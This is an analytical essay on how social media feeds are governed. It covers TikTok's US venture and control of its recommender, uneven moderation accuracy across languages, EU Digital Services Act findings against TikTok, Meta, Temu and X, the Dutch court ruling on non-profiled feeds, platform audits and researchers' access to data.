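Retraining TikTok's recommender on American data doesn't necessarily give the US venture control over what the feed optimizes for. If the feed ranks videos by a weighted sum of predicted probabilities, as X's does with posts, retraining would mainly change the probabilities, while the weights could stay as ByteDance set them. TikTok's actual formula may be quite different, but in any such system someone has to choose the objective as well as train the predictive model.

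In May 2026 Senator Edward Markey (2026) asked the venture whether it would retrain all or only parts of the core system, which data it would use, and when. He also asked whether ByteDance had handed over one copy of the code or would keep supplying updates. According to a Lawfare analysis, this difference is critical because the American company could maintain and change a one-time copy of the algorithm on its own, but would still depend on ByteDance's engineers if they kept supplying it.

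Code review is a limited safeguard. Markey cites a Justice Department official's earlier declaration that TikTok's algorithms contain an estimated two billion lines of code and that Oracle estimated a review would take three years. He also says that if ByteDance sent an urgent security fix containing a hidden change to the ranking, the venture would have to either release it quickly or leave users exposed while checking it. Sifaoui (2026) adds in *The TikTok saga* that Oracle can audit what the algorithm does but can't unilaterally change how it works.

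Justice Department lawyers took a more favourable view in *Application of the No TikTok on Government Devices Act* (2026). They concluded that the venture operates independently and that, because of its retraining, it is inaccurate to attribute the current code to ByteDance. But they were deciding whether federal employees could install the app, and they took their facts from a letter by the venture's general counsel.

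By contrast, the *Tan v. Trump Motion to Amend* (2026), filed by the lawyer Brendan Ballou, alleges that the American and global companies still share software, machine-learning models and staff, and that ByteDance employees receive aggregated data about American users. The petitioners are a shareholder in Alphabet, a shareholder in Meta and a former ByteDance employee, who all say the deal cost them money. The former employee may know a good deal about how the companies work together, but the allegations were untested when Ballou filed them.

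On this evidence, the venture controls American moderation, while ByteDance probably keeps considerable influence over the algorithm's future. The licence would show how much.

After the split, American users kept the same written content rules under a new company. Open Terms Archive recorded that TikTok rewrote seven American documents in January, including its privacy policy and terms of service, but not the Community Guidelines. TikTok's *California AB 587 Social Media Companies Terms of Service Report* (2026), which the venture filed in April, confirms that the guidelines had not changed since the previous report.

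The public record of what happened to the feed is mostly statements and allegations like these, not measurements. A researcher could run matching test accounts in Detroit and Windsor and compare what TikTok recommends. But without similar recordings from before January, any difference might come from local tastes rather than the split. Ibrahim and Girmay argue more generally that outside audits done without a platform's cooperation can describe what people see but should report only limited, correlational conclusions. The venture could get stronger evidence by randomly assigning some users to the old model and others to the retrained one.

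### One rule, two languages

Even within one company, a written rule protects people unequally if the software works better in one language than another. The gap appears in the software's recall (the share of violating posts it catches) and its false-positive rate (the share of harmless posts it wrongly removes).

Suppose a platform applies the same ban to one million posts a day in each of two languages, and 1% of the posts in each language break it.

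| | First language | Second language |
|---|---|---|
| Violating posts | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| Recall | 90% | 60% |
| Violations removed | 9,000 | 6,000 |
| Violations missed | 1,000 | 4,000 |
| False-positive rate | 0.1% | 0.5% |
| Harmless posts removed | 990 | 4,950 |
| Precision (share of removals that are correct) | 90% | 55% |

Speakers of the second language see four times as many violations and lose five times as many harmless posts. A false-positive rate of 0.5% across 990,000 harmless posts means that 4,950 are wrongly removed. The company could make the software more cautious about removing posts, which would spare some harmless ones but miss even more violations. To improve both figures, the company needs a better model or more people who read the language.

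Appeals can widen the gap. If 40% of wrongly penalised authors in the first language get their posts restored, but only 20% in the second, 594 harmless posts stay down in the first language and 3,960 in the second. That is almost seven times as many in the second language, up from five times before appeals.

Equal staffing wouldn't fix this either. If reviewers checked every removal at 60 posts an hour, they would need about 167 hours a day for the first language and 183 for the second. A company could hire almost the same number of reviewers for each and correct most of the wrongful removals. But those reviewers wouldn't see the 4,000 violations that the software missed in the second language unless they also searched the posts it had passed.

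### What the published figures measure

TikTok says it moderates in more than 70 languages and works to apply its rules consistently in all of them. It also reports that in 2024, more than 96% of the content its automated systems removed came down before anyone viewed it. That is a good result for speed, but it doesn't measure accuracy. In the example, the second language would score 100% on the same measure if the software removed all 10,950 posts at upload, even though almost half of those removals were mistakes and 4,000 violations stayed up.

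Another TikTok figure has the same weakness. Human moderators removed 60% fewer videos for shocking or graphic content over the course of 2024, as software took on more of them. This probably spared the moderators some distressing work, but the figure doesn't show whether the software made more mistakes than they did, or in which languages.

California's law on platform reports might have produced more detail, but a federal appeals court found its requirements about categories of content unconstitutional in 2024, and TikTok leaves those disclosures out. The DSA requires the largest platforms to publish more useful figures, including the number of moderators and indicators of accuracy for each official EU language. Readers can therefore compare moderation in German and Maltese, for example. The requirement doesn't cover Bengali, Burmese or Guaraní, though speakers of those languages have at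 least as much reason to want the figures.

Begeek's *TikTok réduit ses équipes de modération aux États-Unis* (2026) reports that TikTok is cutting 250 American jobs and planned to close its Nashville office in October, and connects the cuts to the growing use of AI in moderation. The company says the reorganisation will make it more efficient while keeping users safe. To judge that claim, one would need to know how many of the departing moderators read Spanish, Vietnamese or Haitian Creole, and how error rates in those languages changed after they left.

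### Models that read the rule

Older moderation software learns a rule from thousands of labelled examples, so a new regional rule may require new examples and retraining. A large language model can instead take the written rule and the post as input and check whether the post breaks the rule. A company could in principle use one model for the whole rule table, giving it the German rules for German viewers and the Portuguese rules for Portuguese viewers.

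TikTok told California that it was starting to use language models in moderation, and that they could be faster, more precise and more consistent than human moderators. It also uses models to extract factual claims from videos for moderators to check, a more limited task than deciding whether a claim breaks a rule. TikTok's general claim about precision is weak evidence that a model will follow an unfamiliar regional rule in a language with little training data.

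An ordinary accuracy score can hide this failure. Suppose two countries' rules agree on 90% of test posts. A model that always applies the first country's rule perfectly, regardless of its instructions, will score 100% in that country and 90% in the second. Its average of 95% looks excellent, but in the second country it gets every post wrong where the two rules differ.

A better test would give the model the same post with each country's rule in turn, and count how often its answer correctly changes or stays the same. The platform would need to repeat the test in every language it uses, with posts by local speakers. Translated posts tend to lose the slang and coded insults that make moderation difficult, so a model could pass in translation and still miss threats that local readers would recognise.

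## Assessing a feed's risks and changing its design

A platform can apply every rule in its table correctly, in every language, and still harm people through the order in which it shows them lawful videos. The DSA therefore requires designated services to look for harm in their own design and reduce it. The Toronto app has too few users in the EU for this duty to apply.

### From a risk to a design change

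Under Article 34, a company must first identify the systemic risks its service creates in the EU, including the spread of illegal content and harm to fundamental rights, elections, public health, minors and mental wellbeing. It must do this every year, and before it launches a feature likely to have a critical effect on these risks. A risk is easier to test if the company specifies the people, the content and the mechanism. For example, "Teenagers who watch weight-loss videos may be shown so many more that their eating suffers" is specific enough to test, while "Our feed may affect mental health" is too vague.

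Next, as Isola (2026) explains in *Can the EU Make TikTok Take Responsibility for Its Rabbit Holes?*, Article 34(2)(a) requires the company to consider whether and how the design of its recommender system influences each risk. A randomised trial is usually the best way to find out. For example, a platform could assign 100,000 users at random to each of three feeds and count how many people in each group see more than 50 weight-loss videos in a day.

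| Feed | People who see more than 50 | Reduction |
|---|---|---|
| Current feed | 3,000 | |
| Current feed with a "not interested" button | 2,900 | 3% |
| Feed that limits repetition | 1,200 | 60% |

Article 35 then requires reasonable, proportionate and effective measures, which can include changes to the interface, the company's terms or the ranking. The button is the milder measure in this invented trial, but it barely works. Before choosing the limit, the company should find out how it would harm users, for instance how many would lose cookery or running videos because the software mistakes them for weight-loss content. It also needs to repeat the trial later, because the videos, users and ranking model will have changed.

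### When a poor assessment is itself a breach

A company can break the law by assessing its risks poorly. In May 2026 the European Commission fined Temu, a shopping platform, €200 million for failing to properly assess the risk of illegal products. According to Lewis Silkin's *European Commission fines Temu €200 million for breaching the Digital Services Act*, Temu had relied on general information about online shopping instead of evidence from its own service. The Commission sent mystery shoppers, who found that many of the chargers they bought failed basic safety tests and that many baby toys had parts that could suffocate a child.

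Temu had also not properly assessed how its recommender system and its paid influencers could spread illegal products. The Commission did not have to show that a particular recommendation had led to a particular injury. It described a failure to assess risks as an especially serious breach, because the rest of the system depends on the assessment. Temu had until 28 August to submit a plan for fixing these failures. The larger fine on AliExpress in July was for both poor risk assessment and poor mitigation.

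Repeating an assessment every year achieves little if nobody acts on it. On 3 December 2026 the European Commission issued a preliminary finding that Meta had failed to protect Facebook and Instagram users from scam advertisements. According to the Commission's *Commission preliminarily finds Meta in breach of the Digital Services Act* (2026), the risk stayed largely unchanged through Meta's first four annual reports, even though the company had identified it.

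### TikTok's endless feed

The Commission has taken its scrutiny of feed design furthest with TikTok. In February 2026 it issued a preliminary finding on the app's infinite scroll, autoplay, push notifications and highly personalised recommender system. The Commission believes that by constantly rewarding users with new videos, TikTok encourages them to keep scrolling and puts their brains into "autopilot mode", which may lead to compulsive use.

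According to the European Commission's *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok's addictive design in breach* (2026), TikTok's assessment disregarded how long minors spent on the app at night and how often users opened it. TikTok can easily measure both. The Commission also thought the existing protections were weak, because users can dismiss the screen-time reminders and parents need time and skill to set up the controls.

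The European Commission wants TikTok to disable infinite scroll "over time", introduce effective screen-time breaks, including at night, and adapt its recommender. BEUC, a European consumer organisation, welcomed the acknowledgement that addictive design can harm adults as well as children, according to SCL's *European Commission says TikTok's addictive design breaches DSA* (2026). TikTok called the findings a "categorically false and entirely meritless depiction" of its platform and promised to challenge them, according to Stokel-Walker's *The EU Wants to Label 'Addictive Design' a Systemic Risk* (2026).

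### Down the rabbit hole

On 6 November 2026 the European Commission issued a second preliminary finding about TikTok's For You feed, this time on what it recommends. The more a user interacts with one kind of video, the more of that kind the feed shows. *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok’s ‘For You’ feed in breach* argues that such "rabbit holes" can damage mental health when the videos are about sadness, isolation or body image.

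A simplified feed shows how this could happen without anyone at the company intending it. Suppose 5% of a teenager's videos are about weight loss, and she watches those for twice as long as the others. In each session, the feed divides its places among themes in proportion to the time she spent on them in the last one. If s is the share of weight-loss videos in one session, the share in the next is

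s′ = 2s / (1 + s)

because she spends 2s units of time on weight loss and 1 − s on everything else. Over five sessions the share rises from 5% to about 10%, 17%, 30%, 46% and 63%. Now suppose she presses "not interested", and this halves the ratio of weight-loss videos to others. The share drops to 46%, but if she goes on watching as before, it is back at 63% one session later.

TikTok's real system uses more signals than this, but the Commission describes a similar pattern. Officials told Martin that refreshing the feed helps only briefly and that "not interested" stops working after a while (*EU accuses TikTok of trapping users in harmful 'rabbit holes'*, 2026). The Commission also believes TikTok prioritizes viewing time over a user's choice to see less of something, according to The Brussels Times' *EU flags TikTok's algorithm for amplifying mental health and body image risks* (2026).

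Based on this diagnosis, it recommends that TikTok rely more on what users explicitly say they want, stop using viewing time as a signal, make its controls easier to find and use, and test the algorithm regularly. In the simplified feed, dropping viewing time would hold the share at 5%. In a real feed, likes and shares could still create a loop, though probably a slower one, because people watch far more videos than they like.

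TikTok said the findings are "fundamentally inaccurate and distort our platform’s architecture" (Chan, 2026, *EU says 'rabbit hole' video feeds on TikTok violate its digital rules*). The company also said it has a record of giving users direct control over what they see. TikTok can now inspect the Commission's file and respond in writing before any final decision.

The investigators obtained internal documents and data from TikTok and analysed about 20,000 videos with help from psychologists, psychiatrists and experts in system design. They say they didn't need the exact algorithm. This is plausible for showing that the feed repeats itself, since anyone can count the videos it serves. The effect of that repetition on people is harder to show. Someone who already feels low may look for sad videos, so a link between heavy viewing and poor mental health would not establish which came first.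 But the DSA requires companies to assess and reduce risks without waiting for proof of harm to each user.

### What TikTok had measured

TikTok acknowledged in its 2025 risk assessment that personalised recommendations may narrow what people see, and that repeatedly viewing some themes may harm wellbeing even if every video follows the platform's rules. The company called videos on such themes "Concentrated Content".

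The assessment is much weaker on measurement. As Isola explains, TikTok gave a single set of ratings to a broad category, "Online Engagement Risks", that also includes dangerous challenges and excessive use. It rated the severity medium-high, the probability "likely", and the overall risk medium-high before protective measures and medium after them. These ratings don't show how likely a 15-year-old is to receive 50 videos about dieting in an evening, or how much TikTok's measures reduce that likelihood.

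TikTok's main measure is a set of "dispersion" models, which are meant to avoid recommending a series of similar videos on sensitive themes. TikTok did not disclose how much repetition it tolerates. The limit matters because a rule that only barred showing two similar videos in a row would still let every other video be about weight loss. Someone who watched 200 videos a day could see 100 about weight loss.

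To support the "medium" rating, TikTok cited its removals of videos that broke its policies on self-harm and dangerous challenges. Isola points out that dispersion applies to videos TikTok does not remove, so the number of removals can't show whether dispersion works. She also found that TikTok judged its user controls by how many people adopted them, not by whether those people then saw less of the content.

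TikTok may have had better evidence. Martin describes the case of Chase Nasca, who died by suicide at 16 in February 2022. He had been watching one video after another about sadness and suicide. According to an internal TikTok review reported by Bloomberg, he was in a control group of about 10% of users from whom TikTok withheld changes intended to prevent repeated exposure. If TikTok chose that group at random, it could have compared the group with other users and calculated how much the changes helped, which is the figure its public assessment needed. The case also shows the ethical risk of such trials. A company should keep them short, leave out people at high risk, and extend a protection to everyone once it has good evidence that the protection works.

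### How large the fine could be

The maximum fine is 6% of annual worldwide turnover, or about 22 days' revenue. The amount for TikTok is less certain, because sources differ on whose turnover they use and neither TikTok nor its parent, ByteDance, publishes its global revenue. Stokel-Walker applies the percentage to ByteDance, which reportedly hoped for sales of $186 billion in 2025. This would give a ceiling of about $11 billion. The Brussels Times refers to TikTok's own turnover, which would give a smaller figure.

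TikTok does not face an imminent fine over its feed. The November preliminary finding was the fifth against the company, which has so far avoided far-reaching consequences, according to Zentrum für Digitalrechte und Demokratie's *EU-Kommission entdeckt bei TikTok das Kaninchenloch* (2026). The German group argues that the European Commission could intervene before the case ends.

Even a large fine may not change the feed. In *Europe's Summer of Digital Services Act Enforcement Targets Platform Design*, Chapman (2026) notes that technology companies have absorbed a decade of penalties without fundamentally changing how they do business. He proposes that regulators set measurable targets for safety tools and appoint independent monitors to check the results. The commitments AliExpress made in June 2025 set a precedent by providing for a monitoring trustee. For TikTok, a suitable target might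 be the share of minors who see more than a set number of body-image videos in a day, since an instruction to "improve dispersion" would be almost impossible to check.

### Instagram, Facebook and X

The Commission's July 2026 preliminary finding on Instagram and Facebook closely resembles its February one on TikTok. The Commission found that Meta, too, had disregarded information about how long minors used its apps at night and had failed to consider how optimising formats such as reels and stories could lead to compulsive use. Users could dismiss Meta's time-management tools, including those turned on by default for teenagers.

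The remedies differ slightly. In *Commission preliminarily finds the addictive design of Instagram and Facebook in breach* (2026), the European Commission asks Meta to turn off autoplay and infinite scroll by default, which would presumably let users turn them back on. It also wants a "less engagement-oriented" recommender, a much vaguer request than the one it made to TikTok in November, which named viewing time as the signal to drop. Meta could claim to have complied after cutting the weight on comments by only a tenth. A separate inquiry into rabbit holes on Instagram and Facebook is still open, and the TikTok case gives Meta a good idea of what to expect.

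Verfassungsblog's *Press-Release Governance* (2026) calls the legal basis for the July finding contestable and argues that the decision makes more sense as strategy and symbolism. Because Article 35 offers companies a range of measures, Meta could challenge the finding by arguing that it may choose another way to reduce the same risk. To win that argument, it would need evidence that its alternative works.

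The case against X is at an earlier stage. The Commission opened its investigation in December 2023. On 26 January 2026, seven weeks after fining X over transparency, it extended the investigation to how X manages the risks of its recommender systems. Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission extended investigation into X regarding recommender systems risk management* lists no finding on the recommender since then. Given X's published weights, it would be useful to ask whether the company tested if users saw less harassment, or less news, after it cut the weight of a reply.

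By early December 2026 the Commission had not announced a final decision on the design of any of these feeds, but it settled a different dispute with Meta on 3 December. Euronews' *Meta must make it easier to report illegal content under EU rules* (2026) describes Meta's legally binding commitments to simplify its reporting tools and give users more ways to challenge moderation decisions.

### A feed without profiling

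Two other articles give users some control over ranking without requiring proof of a systemic risk. Under Article 27, a platform must explain in its terms which criteria matter most in its recommendations and why some matter more than others. X could meet this duty by explaining that replies count for more than likes, without publishing the exact weights. If a platform offers several ways to order a feed, it must let users choose between them easily in the part of the app where the feed appears. Article 38 requires designated services to offer, for each recommender system, at least one option that does not rely on profiling, meaning the use of personal data to predict what someone will like. The usual example is a chronological feed of the accounts a person follows.

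Meta offered a feed not based on profiling on Facebook and Instagram, but it was hard to find, and the profiled feed came back whenever a user closed and reopened the app. Bits of Freedom, a Dutch digital rights group, complained to the Irish regulator with other organisations in April 2025, and took Meta to court in Amsterdam before the Dutch elections that October.

The court ruled for Bits of Freedom on 2 October 2025. It held that moving to another part of the app is not a decision to give up the chosen feed, and that making people choose again each time causes "choice fatigue" and infringes their autonomy. It therefore treated the automatic reset as a dark pattern, a design that manipulates users, which Article 25 forbids. Golunova (2025) reports in *Dutch court orders Meta to ensure Dutch users’ right* that the court gave Meta two weeks to make the choice permanent for users in the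 Netherlands, with a penalty of €100,000 a day up to €5 million. According to Bits of Freedom (2025), the judge reasoned that a choice that does not persist defeats the law's purpose of giving users real control.

Meta had argued that the changes would take six to twelve months and that any order should expire after the elections. Fabbri (2026), in *Ineffective by design*, points out that Meta was in effect asking for an order it would never have to obey. The court extended the deadline to the end of 2025, and Meta made the changes on 6 January 2026, about three months after the ruling. That was much faster than its estimate but too late for the elections. Around 4% of users kept the old interface until at least mid-March, which Meta attributed to technical problems.

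On appeal, Meta contested only procedural points, mainly whether the case had been urgent. It lost in March 2026, and the judges doubled the maximum penalty to €10 million. Chapman puts Meta's revenue at $650 million a day, so the company takes in €10 million in less than half an hour. The order's precision and deadline probably did more to change the app than the size of the penalty.

Meta has since appealed to the Dutch Supreme Court, which will review how the lower courts applied the law but not the facts. A win for Meta could bring back the old design, while a win for Bits of Freedom could influence how courts elsewhere in the EU read Articles 27 and 38. Meta also argues that the Commission and European regulators should decide the matter, not national courts. Fabbri rejects this legal argument because the DSA lets private parties sue, but he notes that the Commission has given little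 guidance on what these controls should look like.

It is also unclear how many people will use the alternative feeds that Article 38 requires. In August 2025 the Commission sought outside experts to model, among other things, how often users change their recommendation settings. If only 2% of teenagers choose a chronological feed, for example, Article 38 will protect very few of the people in the TikTok case, and the design of the default feed will matter far more.

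### Where the remedies apply

| Case | Change sought or ordered | Status in early December 2026 | Territory |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Bits of Freedom v. Meta* | Keep a user's choice of a feed without profiling | In place since January; Supreme Court case pending | Netherlands only |
| TikTok, addictive design | Disable infinite scroll over time; add effective breaks; adapt the recommender | Preliminary finding | No change ordered yet; the duty concerns the EU |
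| TikTok, rabbit holes | Drop viewing time; follow explicit preferences; test regularly | Preliminary finding | No change ordered yet; the duty concerns the EU |
| Instagram and Facebook, addictive design | Turn off autoplay and infinite scroll by default; add effective breaks; adapt the recommender | Preliminary finding | No change ordered yet; the duty concerns the EU |
| X's recommender systems | None specified | Investigation | None |
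| Temu | Carry out a proper risk assessment | Fined; action plan was due in August | Risks to consumers in the EU |

Of the cases here, only the Dutch one has forced a company to change a feed, and Meta made the change only in the Netherlands. Instagram users there can choose a chronological feed and keep it. Instagram resets the feeds of users in Belgium, even though they have the same rights under the same EU law.

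A company may have more reason to keep a design change local than to keep a content rule local. Using one list of banned content worldwide can save money. But if turning off autoplay reduces viewing by 5%, a platform funded by advertising loses revenue in every country where it turns autoplay off, so it will probably limit the change to places that require it. American TikTok users are even less likely to benefit automatically from changes required elsewhere, since a separate company now retrains their algorithm.

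### Do design rules avoid the dispute over speech?

The case for design rules is that countries with very different speech laws might still accept them. Germany and the United States have different laws on Holocaust denial, for example, but parents in both might agree that an app should let a 14-year-old stop scrolling at two in the morning. Officials told Martin that the rabbit-hole case was not about removing content. Investigators chose videos that were legal and within TikTok's own rules, including trends such as "what I eat in a day", and one official called this the "least harmful" category.

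The objection is that changing what a feed amplifies also changes who gets heard. The DSA treats demotion as a form of moderation. Even a rule that mentions no subject can change who gets heard. For example, a feed might score each video by adding the share of it that a viewer is predicted to watch to twice the probability of a like.

| Clip | Predicted share watched | Probability of a like | Score with viewing time | Score without it |
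|---|---|---|---|---|
| Demonstration in Lagos | 0.80 | 0.05 | 0.90 | 0.10 |
| Football | 0.50 | 0.15 | 0.80 | 0.30 |

People watch the video of the Nigerian police charge almost to the end, but few want to "like" it. When the platform stops using viewing time to rank posts, the football clip moves above the police video. Fewer people then see what the police did, even though the regulator has expressed no opinion about them.

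That is a real cost, but it doesn't turn every design rule into a rule about speech. The existing formula also favours some speakers over others, and no ranking is neutral between the two clips. It matters more whether the platform can apply a rule without knowing what a video is about, as it can when it turns off autoplay, adds a pause at midnight or ignores viewing time. A government would find it hard to target its critics with such rules.

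A limit on repeated videos about sadness or body image is different, because someone has to decide which videos count. A bereavement group and a woman describing her recovery from anorexia could both lose viewers who want to hear from them. A government that considers protest videos bad for people's wellbeing could use the same method to limit them. China already requires platforms to promote "mainstream values", which is a ranking rule based on subject matter. Limits based on subject matter should therefore have to pass the same tests of legality, necessity and proportionality as a demotion rule, and the company should publish the list of themes.

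Dropping viewing time as a signal, as the Commission asked in November, does not depend on what videos contain, whereas TikTok's existing dispersion models do. Giving more weight to explicit preferences, which the Commission also seeks, falls between the two because users choose the themes they want. This change is the easiest to defend on free-expression grounds, because users who ask for videos about grief can still get them. It may offer less protection to users who ask for videos that are making them ill.

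The Commission has proposed writing part of this into law. Its KIDS Act, introduced in September 2026, would forbid platforms from relying solely on engagement signals when they recommend content to children, and officials say the TikTok investigation directly inspired the provision. The word "solely" leaves a large gap, because a platform could arguably comply by giving 1% of the weight to a child's stated interests and 99% to engagement.

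Other countries that want to borrow from these cases will also find it easier to apply remedies that don't depend on a post's content. A platform can stop using viewing time to rank posts in Burmese or Guaraní as easily as in German, but it can limit body-image videos only in languages where its software can recognise them.

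## Letting outsiders check the algorithm

If TikTok told the European Commission that it had stopped using viewing time to rank videos, someone would have to inspect the system or compare its recommendations before and after the change to confirm this. The DSA provides for several kinds of check, and researchers have developed others that don't require the company's help.

| Check | Source of the evidence | What it can show | What it can't show |
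|---|---|---|---|
| Transparency reports and the decisions database | The company | How often it moderates, on what grounds and with how many people | Whether its decisions were right, or how it ranks everything else |
| Independent audit | An auditor the company pays, with access to its staff and systems | Whether procedures and controls exist and work when tested | How the feed behaves at other times |
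| Researcher access | Data the company supplies | Patterns across many posts and, with internal data, some of their causes | Anything the company leaves out |
| Artificial accounts | The live service | What the service shows to a user who behaves in a set way | What real people see, or why |
| Donated data | Volunteers' own feeds | What those people saw | What people unlike them saw |

### What companies report about themselves

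When a platform restricts a post, the DSA requires it to give the affected user a statement of reasons. All but the smallest platforms must also send a copy, without personal data, to a public database run by the Commission. Each entry records the type of restriction, whether it is based on law or the company's terms, whether software made the decision, and the European countries where it applies. Anyone can use the database to count how many videos TikTok reported demoting in Portugal last week.

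The entries leave out the posts, so nobody can use them to tell a justified demotion from a mistake. They list only European countries, so a worldwide removal looks the same as an EU-wide one. They also cover moderation but not ordinary ranking, so when X cut the weight of a reply, it may have changed the reach of many posts without having to add an entry. The woman in Lagos may not be entitled to a statement of reasons, because the DSA covers services offered to people in the EU.

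The moderator numbers for each EU language come from the transparency reports that Article 42 requires designated services to publish twice a year. Saffari and Pierri (2026), in *Auditing Exposure to Harmful Content on TikTok using Multimodal Language Models*, cite averages for TikTok in 2023 and 2024 of about 620 moderators for French, 396 for Italian and 98 for Swedish. Relative to population, France and Sweden have similar coverage, with roughly one moderator for every 110,000 inhabitants, compared with one for every 150,000 in Italy. Even the adjusted figures measure effort rather than accuracy, and a small team with good software might make fewer mistakes than a large one.

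Companies must also publish their risk assessments and audit reports, but may remove confidential information first. When someone asked the Commission for X's risk assessment, the Commission refused to consider releasing it, arguing that it could presume such reports were confidential. The European Ombudsman (2026), who investigates complaints about EU institutions, rejected that argument. She closed her inquiry in February 2026 and expressed regret that the Commission had not followed her recommendation.

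### What the auditors did

Under Article 37, each designated service must pay for an independent audit every year. The auditor can question staff and inspect internal systems, which few other outsiders can do. If the audit opinion is not fully positive, the auditor must recommend changes, and the company must adopt them or explain why not.

*Beyond the Checkbox* (Solarova, Mesarčík and colleagues, 2026) compares how auditors tested three rules that depend on algorithms. It draws on four reports from the first round of audits, about 180 pages in all. The accounting firm EY audited YouTube, Facebook and Instagram, and its rival KPMG audited TikTok.

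| Rule | YouTube | Facebook and Instagram | TikTok |
|---|---|---|---|
| Users can choose between ranking options | Compared recommendations before and after changing the option | Checked that the option existed and was easy to reach | Could not get enough evidence for the whole period |
| No profiling-based ads for users the platform is reasonably certain are minors | Said the system sorted minors from adults with reasonable accuracy, but gave no figures | Accepted the age users had stated | Left age detection unexamined because of a Commission investigation |
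| No ads targeted by profiling with sensitive data, such as health or religion | Checked that advertisers could choose only approved targeting options | Relied on contracts that made others responsible for the data | Tested a filter that blocks forbidden keywords |

On the first rule, YouTube's auditors checked whether the recommendations changed, whereas Meta's checked whether the control worked. A "not interested" button that hardly changes the feed would pass the Meta audit. The Facebook and Instagram reports were also nearly identical, although people use the two apps differently.

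Where KPMG admitted that its evidence was limited, it gave TikTok negative conclusions, while other companies received positive ones based on less detailed explanations. This could reward a company for hiring a less demanding auditor. *What X's Corrected Action Under the DSA Fixes on Data Access* (Bekavac and Palmieri, 2026) reports that X received the only critical report of the first round and then changed auditors. The DSA forbids fees that depend on the result of an audit, but it doesn't stop a dissatisfied company from hiring a different auditor the next year.

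Solarova and colleagues read only the public versions of the reports, so some of the missing detail may be in confidential annexes. They covered only three of the many rules. The reports describe the year to June 2024, and auditors may have improved since then.

They object mainly to the method. The auditors followed a general assurance standard whose techniques come from financial auditing, where a control that works today will probably work tomorrow. A recommender changes as the company retrains it and as users respond. A company's own explanations can also mislead an auditor who relies on them. Earlier research found that TikTok gave "You commented on similar videos" as the reason for 34% of the videos it showed to accounts that had never commented on anything. Solarova and colleagues therefore want auditors to add weeks-long tests with simulated users and keep traditional methods for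 matters such as security and staffing, which simulated users can't check.

### A checklist for fundamental rights

Auditors must also judge how well a company has assessed the risks its service poses to fundamental rights, but the rules give them little guidance. *Click, Branch, Audit* (Sekwenz, Winkler and colleagues, 2026), published in September, provides a decision tree that takes an assessor through the problem one question at a time.

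To assess X's violence filter, for example, the assessor confirms that the DSA applies to X and describes the situation, in this case a protest abroad. She identifies the part of the system involved, the filter applied after ranking, and the people it affects, such as Nigerians living in Portugal. Under the toolkit, no group is permanently vulnerable, so she asks how this filter might put these people in a vulnerable position at this moment. For example, they may depend on X for news that Portuguese media don't carry.

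She then identifies the right at stake, the freedom to receive information, and applies a proportionality test to decide whether the filter's interference with it is justified. Next, she rates how serious, widespread, lasting and reversible the interference is, and how it harms people in practice. The final report records every answer, so readers who disagree can find the step they dispute.

That would improve on a broad rating such as "medium", which TikTok gave its online engagement risks. But the toolkit only organises judgments. Someone still has to find the facts behind them, such as how many viewers in Portugal lost the clip. Sekwenz and colleagues refined the toolkit in three workshops with 4, 11 and 20 experts, using two imaginary users. The next step should be to give several assessors the same real system and see whether they reach similar conclusions.

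### Getting the data

Article 40 gives researchers two ways to look for those facts. Article 40(4) covers data the public can't see, such as records of who was shown a post or how often a filter demoted it. National regulators vet these requests. *Time To Deliver* (Seiling, Ohme and colleagues, 2025) reports that the Commission adopted the detailed rules on 2 July 2025. The route opened fully that October. Article 40(12) covers data that is already public on the platform and is open to a wider group, including researchers with no university post. Platforms decide these requests, and a refusal can end up in court. Tech Policy Press' *How Researchers Won a Legal Fight to Access X's Data* describes one such case, between the research organisation DRI and X.

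Access to public data is less useful if the data is incomplete. Bekavac and Palmieri ran artificial accounts on Instagram and TikTok during the 2024 US and 2025 German elections and recorded everything the apps sent them. They then requested the same posts through Meta's and TikTok's research tools. Meta's tool left out 49.35% of the Instagram posts because the accounts behind them had too few followers. It also could not supply stories, which disappear after 24 hours, because new content can take up to four days to reach it. Within weeks, between 17.7% and 23.3% of the TikTok posts had become unavailable, often because TikTok had removed them for breaking its rules. The rate was about twice as high for political posts.

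TikTok's research tool also supplied only 32 of the 186 pieces of information that its website sends to a user's browser with each video. Many of the missing 154 may be trivial technical details, but they include moderation labels and signs of demotion, which a researcher would need to find out whether a platform treats the same post differently in two countries.

### The fine on X

On 5 December 2025 the Commission fined X €120 million in the first decision to penalise a company under the DSA. Access to public data was one of three issues in the case. The Commission addressed the decision to Elon Musk personally as well as to three of his companies, because it considered them a single economic unit under his control.

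| Ground | Fine | What the Commission found |
|---|---|---|
| Deceptive design (Article 25) | €45 million | X sold "verified" status without properly verifying who the buyers were |
| Advertising archive (Article 39) | €35 million | People could not search the archive properly, and many advertisements were missing |
| Researchers' access to public data (Article 40(12)) | €40 million | X turned away eligible researchers, charged for access and banned independent collection |

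For 13 years, a blue checkmark meant that Twitter had confirmed who was behind an account. Under Musk, the company began selling the same symbol to subscribers. *What the EU's X Decision Reveals About How the DSA Is Enforced* (Fabbri, 2026) reports that X's staff spent an average of 53 to 79 seconds reviewing each application and that a user needed three clicks to find out what the checkmark now meant. X also ranked subscribers' replies higher, so an impostor who paid could look verified and reach more people.

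Article 39 requires an archive of advertisements that anyone can search by several criteria at once. To search X's archive, a person had to name one advertiser, one EU country and a period, then wait 200 seconds for a spreadsheet. This made it practically impossible to find a scam by an unknown advertiser, and checking one advertiser in all 27 member states, one search at a time, would have meant waiting 90 minutes. The European Commission's *Commission Decision of 5.12.2025* (2025) describes the 200-second delay as intentional, since its own engineers got the same reports in 15 seconds.

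The Commission also relied on a French study that started from 31,362 advertisements shown to 151 X users in France. The researcher drew 250 of them at random and found only 58% in the archive. A company can hardly answer such evidence by pointing to its procedures, because the study compares the archive with what people saw. X's own auditor had also criticised the search tool as too hard for an average user.

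X approved no research applications before 26 January 2024, five months after the duty began. By 8 May it had rejected 243 and approved about 12, or 4.7% of those it had decided. It justified half of the rejections by saying that the research did not appear to be solely about systemic risks in the EU. The Commission thought X was reading that condition far too narrowly. X replied that it might have made a few isolated mistakes and that the Commission had given it too little guidance. The Commission reduced the fine somewhat because the law was new, but found that all three breaches had lasted at least 27 months. X is contesting the decision in court.

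### Did the fine punish speech?

Republicans on the House Judiciary Committee published the decision on 28 January 2026 and called its reasoning a pretext for censorship. Jackson and Szóka (2026) reply in *How the House Judiciary GOP Misread Europe's €120 million X Decision* that none of the decision's three grounds concerns the content of posts. They add that American consumer law would probably also treat the checkmark as deceptive.

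The critics of the fine are wrong on this point, because X could comply with the whole decision and leave every post online. A more reasonable worry is that researchers will use the data to press for stricter moderation. Some may, but others could use it to show that X suppresses too much, and X's critics and defenders both need evidence on whether it does.

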